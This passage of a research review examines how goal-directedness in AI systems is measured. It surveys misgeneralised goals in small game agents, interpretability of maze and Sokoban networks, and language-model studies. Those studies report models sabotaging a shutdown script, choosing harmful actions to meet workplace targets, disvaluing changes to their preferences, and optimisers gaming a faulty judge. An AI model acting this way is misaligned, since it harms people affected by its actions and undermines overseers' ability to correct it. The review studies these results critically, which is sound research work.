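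MEG = max over *q* of E[Σ (log *q*(*d*) − log(1/*n*))]

Here *q* is one of these model policies, and *q*(*d*) is the probability it gives to the decision *d* that the system makes. There are *n* options, so random choice would give that decision a probability of 1/*n*. Σ adds up the results for all the decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural.

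In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. It sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

The figure for random choice is log 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

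The score can be read as an amount of evidence, which adds up to 1.9 over ten such choices. If the mouse goes to the cheese in eight of the ten, that record is about seven times as probable under the cheese model as under random choice.

The measure gives Alexander's robot different scores in different rooms. Suppose the utility function is minus the amount of blue, a blue object is in front of the robot half the time, and a shot destroys it. When the object is there, the function predicts that the robot will fire, which gains 0.69. When it isn't, firing doesn't change the amount of blue, so the function predicts nothing and gains 0. The average is about 0.35. In the room with the hologram, firing never changes the amount of blue, so the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything its decisions can't affect. The robot's program is the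 same in both rooms, so the score is a property of the robot and the room together, not of the robot alone.

Some of the earlier ambiguities reappear in the measure. Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, positive or negative, leaves the score unchanged. A machine that earns one cent per paperclip therefore gets the same score for pursuing money as for pursuing paperclips. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that users could distinguish the two mice by giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. For simplicity they use the unsigned version, which fits the intuitive idea of measuring how unlikely a system's results are to be accidental.

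An observer may not know which utility function to test. She might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to a class of functions by using whichever function in the class predicts best. The score depends heavily on the class. Even the jerking arm gets the maximum score if the class includes Shah's function, which gives a point for each action the policy would take. If the class includes only functions of the number of paperclips, and the arm touches no wire, the score is 0.

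## Experiments on small trained agents

Researchers who train small agents in simple games know more than someone who only observes an agent's behaviour. They wrote the reward function, so they know the training objective exactly. They also control the levels, so they can pick two goals that produce the same behaviour in training and build a test level where those goals produce different behaviour. What the agent does in the test level is evidence about which goal it learned, if it learned one.

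### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels and then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward function contained no mistake, since agents had only ever received rewards for coins.

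An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it quite often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. They compared it with a simple program that had no information about the coin and picked at random between three ways of moving right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the program's 55.5 per cent.

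Armstrong and colleagues suspected that even this small advantage came from the agent's skill at staying alive. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation. Across ten training runs with a different learning algorithm, the agents earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. In the original experiment, however, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so some may have kept a weak attraction to it.

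In training, the coin stood next to the wall at the end of the level, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through it. In all 114 trials in which the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. "Move right" therefore describes the agents' behavioural objective better than "reach the wall". But a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs, so the result doesn't show that the network represents a goal.

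The same agents contained something close to an evaluator. Their training method uses a shared network with two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training software uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

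The training objective rewarded the agent for getting the coin. When the character could pass through the wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall. It kept going because this kind of actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move.

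### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments in mazes. In the first, a mouse always found its cheese in the top right-hand corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and these agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

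In the second experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't make either choice wrong, because the target in training was always both yellow and a line. The result is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

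The third task had keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can earn a reward, so an agent does well by collecting all of them. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, five of the keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward.

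In training, the agents had needed keys to get the reward. They went on collecting keys when they no longer needed them, usually before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agents came across them more often than they received rewards.

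They also proposed a way to tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from one that has broken down. The method compares how probable the agent's path is under two sets of explanations, one made up of agents that each head for a particular square and the other of "devices", fixed rules that react to whatever is directly in front of them. In a 20 × 20 grid, a typical path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of e⁻¹⁴·¹ under the first set and e⁻³⁰ under the second, which made it about eight million times as probable under the goal-seeking explanation. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route was more probable under the devices.

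This agrees with common sense, but Langosco and colleagues generated the paths with a script. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in complex games, so their claim that the CoinRun agents pursued a goal rests on people's judgement of what the agents did.

### Following the wrong guide

Most of these experimenters set out to produce a misgeneralised goal, but Shah and colleagues also describe one they found in an existing agent, which another team had built to study how agents learn from others. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a guide that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the guide.

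Shah and colleagues then replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. Giving an agent its reward as an input is therefore not enough to make it pursue reward.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random in this world usually scores about 0 or 1. Following the wrong guide led to a much worse score because the agent was still good at finding its way past obstacles to the spheres.

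### How much variety training needs

One remedy is to add the missing situations to training. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, agents became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find it anywhere in the test levels.

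Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that designers can leave a situation out of training without noticing. Their agent collected apples for reward and picked up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present throughout. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. This new situation arose only because the agent played for longer. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

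Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm used 50 levels with the coin moved to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then pick the correct function by comparing two pictures. After more training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels, up from 59.1. A version that averaged both functions without human input reached 65.4 per cent. They present this as a solution, although the agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Their company owns the algorithm, which makes the result harder for others to check.

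Later work suggests that 2 per cent variety in the training levels is not always enough for agents to learn the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small grid games similar to the earlier mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

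Training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal even when a small share of levels distinguish it from the right one, because scores are averaged over all levels. Suppose reaching the cheese scores 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, so if training stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent is always possible when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin of error that training tolerates. They don't prove how likely training is to find it.

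Their remedy replaces the average score with regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. An agent that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and a regret of 1 when it never reaches the cheese. If a second program keeps choosing the levels with the most regret, the agent trains on far more levels with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that if training brings the worst regret within some margin of its minimum, the agent will also be within that margin of the best score on any mix of the available levels.

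In practice, the second program keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. When 1 per cent of the levels in the corner game were revealing, with the cheese away from the corner, every version of this method succeeded where ordinary training failed. When such levels were rarer, the weaker versions also failed. If there are none in training, a program that only replays levels cannot find any. A program that could edit levels succeeded even then, but only if its edits could move the cheese.

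One version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. It estimated the best possible score on a level from the best score any agent had reached there so far. Agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this version underestimated how much better they could have done. The method also needs a correct reward in every unusual level, so it will help much less when designers can't think of the unusual situation or don't know how to score it.

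### Goals left over from earlier training

In 2026, experimenters moved from asking whether an agent can learn the wrong goal to asking which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Each agent then had to choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

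The reward had never required these agents to rank objects, so their choices could easily have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. They assumed that the difference between two scores sets the probability of each choice, by the same formula as for the two-weight agent with its red door and grey box. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest.

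Twenty-four scores thus summarise most of what an agent does in 276 situations. Unlike the utility function for the jerking arm, this one can be used to make predictions. It is not evidence that the network contains an evaluator, and nobody looked for the scores inside the network.

The scores depended on the whole course of training. Agents that had learned a second target were still attracted to the colour and shape of the first, even when the second had neither. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the second target's new feature. For example, an agent that learned to reach red rings and then red crosses would value red highly, but it would value crosses less than if its first target had been a black ring. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final ranking considerably.

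Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model that tracks how training changes only a few numbers for colours and shapes, much like the weights of the two-weight agent. The model also worked for kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it.

Their agents generally went by shape more than colour, whereas the agent in Langosco and colleagues' second maze went by colour when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. The images and objects were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a general rule about which feature agents follow would have been wrong in one of the two mazes, even though the mazes were similar.

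### Signals for the cheese

All these experiments infer a goal from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

The researchers first tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separated at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths separated, predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would do so. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby. The researchers concluded that the agent had at least two goals, and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

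The network processes a picture of the maze in layers. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers appeared where the cheese was. When Mini and colleagues set a single number in one channel to 5.5, the agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

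They also made two vectors, sets of changes that they could add to or subtract from the whole layer. The cheese vector is the difference between the layer's numbers with and without cheese in the maze. The corner vector is the difference between the layer's numbers for a maze and for a copy in which the top right-hand end of the path is higher up.

| Change to the network | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
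| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | Most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes |
| Copy them from a maze with the cheese in the same place | Most likely move changed in 11% |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on going to the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go to the corner |

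The control was only partial. The agent was harder to steer towards places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The cheese must therefore also affect the agent through parts of the network that Mini and colleagues hadn't found.

The researchers call the 11 channels goal representations, but the channels may be closer to a world model than to an evaluator. In the workshop example, changing the evaluator from paperclips to staples makes the machine produce something else, while changing its record of where the wire is makes it look for the same wire in the wrong place. Altering the cheese channels had the second kind of effect, because the agent went to where the cheese now seemed to be. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from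 the network. The experiments show that researchers can redirect a trained agent by changing a few internal numbers, but they didn't find a separate part that determines how much the cheese is worth.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The maze agent could reach its cheese without planning ahead. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is harder to play without planning. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner leaves it stuck and may make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no separate world model or search procedure. It does several rounds of computation before each move.

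In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found signals inside the network that predict its moves about 50 steps ahead and help cause them. The network's plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute before it has to commit to a plan. Training had rewarded this behaviour.

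In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the plans, they trained a very simple classifier to predict, from the network's 32 numbers for one square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. This classifier did far better than a similar one given only the board.

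These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues could change the internal plans and get the agent to carry out the changed versions.

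Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's channels each represent one direction, and a high value at a square means the agent will push a box on that square in that direction. The weights connecting these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a learned world model. The network uses these weights to extend a path from square to square, and it puts negative values at obstacles.

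These networks therefore have a planner in a reasonable sense, and changing the plan changes the behaviour. But an engineer couldn't remove the planner as she could in the workshop, because the network uses the same channels and weights to store plans, extend them and predict what a push will do. Bush and colleagues found that the network evaluates plans by dropping or improving bad ones, which doesn't require a component that scores finished plans. The targets seem to affect the plan mainly as starting points for the paths the network builds. To make the agent pursue something else, an engineer would probably have to change where those paths begin, as there is no known utility function to replace.

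The Sokoban network is the closest of these agents to Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimiser, since it does something like a search. Whether it explicitly represents an objective depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The researchers didn't test whether it had learned a wrong goal, which they could have done by, for example, training it with every target beside a wall and then moving the targets. Langosco and colleagues found wrong goals, but say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. None of these experiments shows an agent that searches for plans to achieve a goal its designers didn't intend.

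### From mazes to larger systems

The experiments show that a correct reward can produce an agent that competently does something else. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens, because most of the experimenters chose their games to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about their own examples and suggest estimating how many of the features that stay constant in training cause trouble when they change.

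Small agents also can't show some of the behaviour that worries people most about larger systems. A CoinRun agent has no information about its training or its designers, so it can't be deceptively aligned. If it goes to the coin in every test level, the experimenters have good reason to expect the same in similar levels. CoinRun levels last at most 1,000 steps, and nothing the character does can affect the training software, so the agent couldn't protect its goal or gather resources for later even if it had learned a goal that made this worthwhile.

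Larger systems are also harder to look inside. In the maze and Sokoban networks, the internal grids correspond to squares on the board, so a researcher can see a high number move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues also knew from the training mazes that the cheese and the corner were the likely goals. A language model has no internal grid that matches a board, and researchers may not know which goals to look for.

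## Experiments on language models

A maze agent can only have a goal that it learned in training, but a user can also give a language model a goal in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Experimenters then know the exact wording of that goal and can check whether the model's behaviour follows it. They can also ask the model what it prefers.

### Keeping two quantities in balance

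In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models that should keep several quantities in balance would start to maximise one of them. They used two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each of four simulations, a model had 100 turns. On every turn it received the rules, the current state and the history of its actions and rewards, and it replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model had ten runs.

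One simulation has two levels, A and B, which should both stay near 100. Random events push them up or down. The model can raise a level by consuming a resource, but can only wait if a level gets too high. Each unit it consumes earns 1 point. If a level is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the difference. The prompt tells the model to aim for the best rewards, which it can get by keeping both levels near 100.

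The models often managed this for dozens of turns before they went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both levels correctly for about 40 turns, then kept adding to B when B was already too high, and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it consumed 15 units for B on one turn, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. The amounts kept growing, with some interruptions, to 325 on turn 99. Those units earned 325 points, but B was by then 10,984 above its target, so the penalty was 109,840.

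In another simulation, the model can divide up to 10 units per turn between two stocks. Each added unit earns fewer points as its stock grows, and imbalance between the stocks is penalised. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from turn 11 it put every new unit into stock A. By the last turn, A was above 1,000 and B was still at 154. Leaving the penalty aside, the final 10 units earned about 0.9 points in A and would have earned about 6.3 in B. When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a sentence to the prompt saying that balance was beneficial, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

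Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures resemble a runaway optimiser and are too regular to be mere confusion. They also suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own recent answers. The run that reached 325 units fits this second explanation better. The resource was unlimited, so a system maximising B could have asked for a million units at once instead of adding five at a time, whereas a list that begins 15, 20, 25 is easy for a text predictor to continue. In a simulation about harvesting potatoes that grow back, GPT-4o mini also followed a pattern rather than maximising, repeatedly taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes when it could have taken more.

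Experimenters could distinguish between the two explanations by deleting the history, which a model doesn't need to play well. A maximiser would keep consuming, while a model that had been copying its earlier answers would no longer have them to copy.

The study gives no overall failure rates because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked examples from the logs by hand. It shows that a model's behavioural objective can drift even when the stated objective is in its context on every turn. It is much weaker evidence that language models tend to turn into maximisers, particularly since both models are now old and mostly succeeded when they had only one level to control.

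### Targets that compete with other aims

Other experimenters have given models a workplace target that was harmful to meet. In *ManagerBench* (2025), many models chose harmful actions to achieve their operational goals. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. To test whether the models chose these actions because they didn't recognise the harm, the experimenters asked them to rate which of two options was more harmful on a seven-point scale. Their ratings broadly agreed with those of human judges.

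This result resembles the workshop with one evaluator and four planners, where the same scores led to different behaviour. Someone who tested only the models' judgement of harm would have expected better choices. The comparison is only an analogy, because the ratings don't show that a model contains a separate part that judges harm.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in simulated economies. The pressure to break a safety rule came from a user's request, from other actors in the simulation, or from the agent's own pursuit of a performance objective. All eight models broke rules, at rates ranging from 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of cases. These rates combine all three kinds of pressure, so they don't measure how often a performance objective alone would lead a model to cause harm.

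A model's behaviour can also suggest a goal that it doesn't have. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were given a series of problems and instructed to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working, which looks like the self-protection that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. When other researchers then stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared.

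The second result is strong evidence against a stable goal of staying switched on, since a model with such a goal would have had the same reason to resist under the clearer prompt. It is less reassuring for people who use these models, because they rarely rank their instructions in advance. An engineer who asks the workshop's machine to finish an order and also to stop when told may not have thought about which instruction should come first.

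### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Researchers can also try to find out what a model prefers when nobody has given it a goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They tested 23 models available by early 2025, including GPT-4o, by showing each model two outcomes at a time and asking which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".

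Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a range. Outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a number. Suppose the averages are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 0.6, and the model should pick *x* about 73 per cent of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so if the formula fits well, 1,000 numbers summarise all of those choices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the numbers to a sample of pairs and checked them on others.

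The fit improved steadily as models became larger. The largest models had circular preferences, like the fruit buyer's among apples, bananas and cherries, in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples tested. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. When answering freely, for example about which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

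Mazeika and colleagues also trained a simple formula to predict an outcome's utility from the numbers inside a network as it processes a description of that outcome. In the larger models, this worked almost as well as the direct fit. The information is therefore present in the network, a fact that the choices alone could not show. The experiment leaves open whether the network uses this information to choose. Researchers could test that by changing the internal numbers, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze agent.

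Some of the fitted preferences seem relevant to the paperclip story. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences would be reversed, especially their strong preferences. Bostrom predicted that an agent would object to such a change, but Mazeika and colleagues note that their result doesn't show models actively resisting it. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which Bostrom's argument would not lead us to expect from a machine that wanted power as a means to its goal.

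### Ten lives for one

The best-known result is about the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people from a given country:

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They then calculated how many people from one country would have the same utility as one person from another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

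The calculation can turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose two countries have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by 1. The exchange rate is then e raised to the power 1/*a*. If *a* is 1, about 2.7 people from one country equal one from the other. If *a* is 0.43, the rate is about ten to one. A model whose choices depend little on the number of people will therefore appear to value lives in the two countries very unequally, even if it only slightly favours one country's name.

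The ten-to-one rate may not reflect a preference of GPT-4o's at all. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" must pick one even if it has no preference, and weak associations with the names could then decide its answer. Graham and colleagues report that when other researchers repeated such comparisons with a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. This is strong evidence against reading the ten-to-one rate as a value that GPT-4o would act on. It doesn't show that the model has no preferences about anything, because a neutral answer about human lives could also be a habit learned in safety training.

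*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested the fitted preferences in another way, by comparing different grades of one outcome with a fixed alternative. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A has more of whatever made it attractive. The test included models that answered at once and models that reasoned first. According to Graham and colleagues' summary, models at every level of ability often failed it. Graham and colleagues also cite a study in which the values a model expressed depended heavily on the task it was doing.

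A utility function can therefore fit a model's answers very well and still be less informative than it seems. It predicts answers to more questions of the same kind, which is how Mazeika and colleagues tested it, but what a model would do with a company's money is a different kind of question.

### What models say and what they do

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what they choose. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. The results of such comparisons depend a good deal on which answers the experimenter allows. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated ranking of values matched their choices in scenarios much better when they could answer the general questions neutrally, because this removed pairs of values on which they had no clear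 view. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many nearly always did, and the match fell to around zero or below.

A researcher could therefore report a wide or narrow gap between what a model says and what it chooses without changing the model. In both studies, a "choice" is still an answer about a hypothetical case.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) came closer to real choices by making models carry out the tasks they picked. It tested 20 leading models from ten companies. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They took the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, which a general preference for shorter tasks would not explain. Models also preferred well-written questions and questions that asked them to explain a concept or solve a technical problem.

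These preferences seem more real than the exchange rates, because the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. But they are much weaker than a top-level objective. A worker can prefer bending paperclips to sorting staples without caring how many paperclips exist. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a model would try to get more people to ask it to explain concepts.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect behaviour. The experimenters used seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. For each model, they fitted separate utility functions for outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The 28 functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices kept aside for testing, and the worst predicted 88.9 per cent, compared with about half for guessing. The experimenters then used the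 functions' rankings in behavioural experiments and found what the subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap".

If that gap is typical, the fitted function is like the workshop machine that prints its scores and stops. The scores are consistent, but something else determines what the machine does. This would be a serious problem for the claim in *Utility Engineering* that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, because the best evidence for that claim was free-text answers to hypothetical questions.

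### What narrow training leaves behind

Researchers cannot trace any of these preferences to a particular training reward. To study acquired goals under better control, they fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They use the resulting "model organisms" as stand-ins for dangerous systems that nobody has yet had to deal with, much as biologists use laboratory mice.

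Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task in the training examples. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to answer programming requests with insecure code and then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. One possible description is that the model acquired a general goal of doing harm. If so, it should at least give compatible accounts of itself from one conversation to the next.

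Graham and colleagues tested this with 175 short questions. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They chose questions with one clear reading, and with high stakes or an obviously good answer, so that an undecided model would be less likely to look inconsistent. A model could also refuse or say it had no preference, and this counted as consistent if it did so every time. They measured the spread of positions by

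H = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*)

where *p* is the share of answers that take a position and Σ adds up the results for all positions. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, H is 0.69, and raising e to the power H gives 2, the effective number of positions. If one answer in 20 disagrees with the rest, the effective number is about 1.2.

Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable, averaged 1.06. All 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. The fine-tuned models, all made from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did worse. Their average H was higher by 0.10 to 0.85, and the largest increase multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3.

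The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible answers when asked 20 times who it was. Another model was trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that this model took on Hitler's persona, and it did often answer as Hitler when asked who it was, but it was equally likely to say that the user was Hitler. The training seems to have made the model bring up Hitler everywhere, rather than given it an identity with aims of its own.

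Some of the spread in consistency may come from damage to the models. The two least consistent models, one trained on insecure code and the other trained to exploit a stated metric without doing the work, also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Adding longer reasoning to the training examples made both more consistent, though still much less so than the ordinary models. In a small trial with models that had learned politically slanted economics, mixing in unrelated, harmless examples brought consistency back to normal.

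The last result limits what anyone can conclude about goals acquired in ordinary training, which uses an enormous mixture of examples. The models may be muddled because their fine-tuning was narrow. The questions also tested only what models say in conversation, without tools or long tasks. A model could give five different accounts of who it is and still exploit the metric in every programming job. Its behavioural objective in those jobs would be quite clear, even if its answers about itself were useless as evidence.

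### When a search follows a faulty judge

A system can also be optimised for a bad score without having learned that score as a goal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt and kept the versions that a second language model, acting as judge, scored higher. The agent's work included flagging missing tax clauses. One test case had an inverted label, so correct flags looked like false alarms. The program then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

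In another case, a parsing error gave the wrong score to a prompt that had lost most of its content, and the program chose it over all the correctly scored prompts. If the faulty judge had been used only once, the error would only have produced a wrong score. Because the search selected prompts by score, the error changed what the agent did, as in the example of the workshop's wire offcuts.

The agent could have behaved this way without any information about the judge, simply by following its prompt. An engineer who examined the agent for a hidden goal of scoring well would probably find none, because the optimisation for the score happened in the program around it.

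### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would go wrong in the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of language models' error is consistent in this way. They did the research in the summer of 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models.

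They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose four machines should each make 100 paperclips a day, and each alternates between two outputs.

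| Daily output | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 84 and 96 | 100 | 36 | 0.26 |
| 98 and 104 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this measure to each task. For multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, they compared probabilities over the answers. For programming, they recorded which tests a model's code passed.

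The most consistent finding of Hägele and colleagues was that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. As Qwen3 models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but a system that acts in the world usually can't take an action 30 times and use the average.

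Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks became larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpreted this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They concluded that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

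### What the measure leaves out

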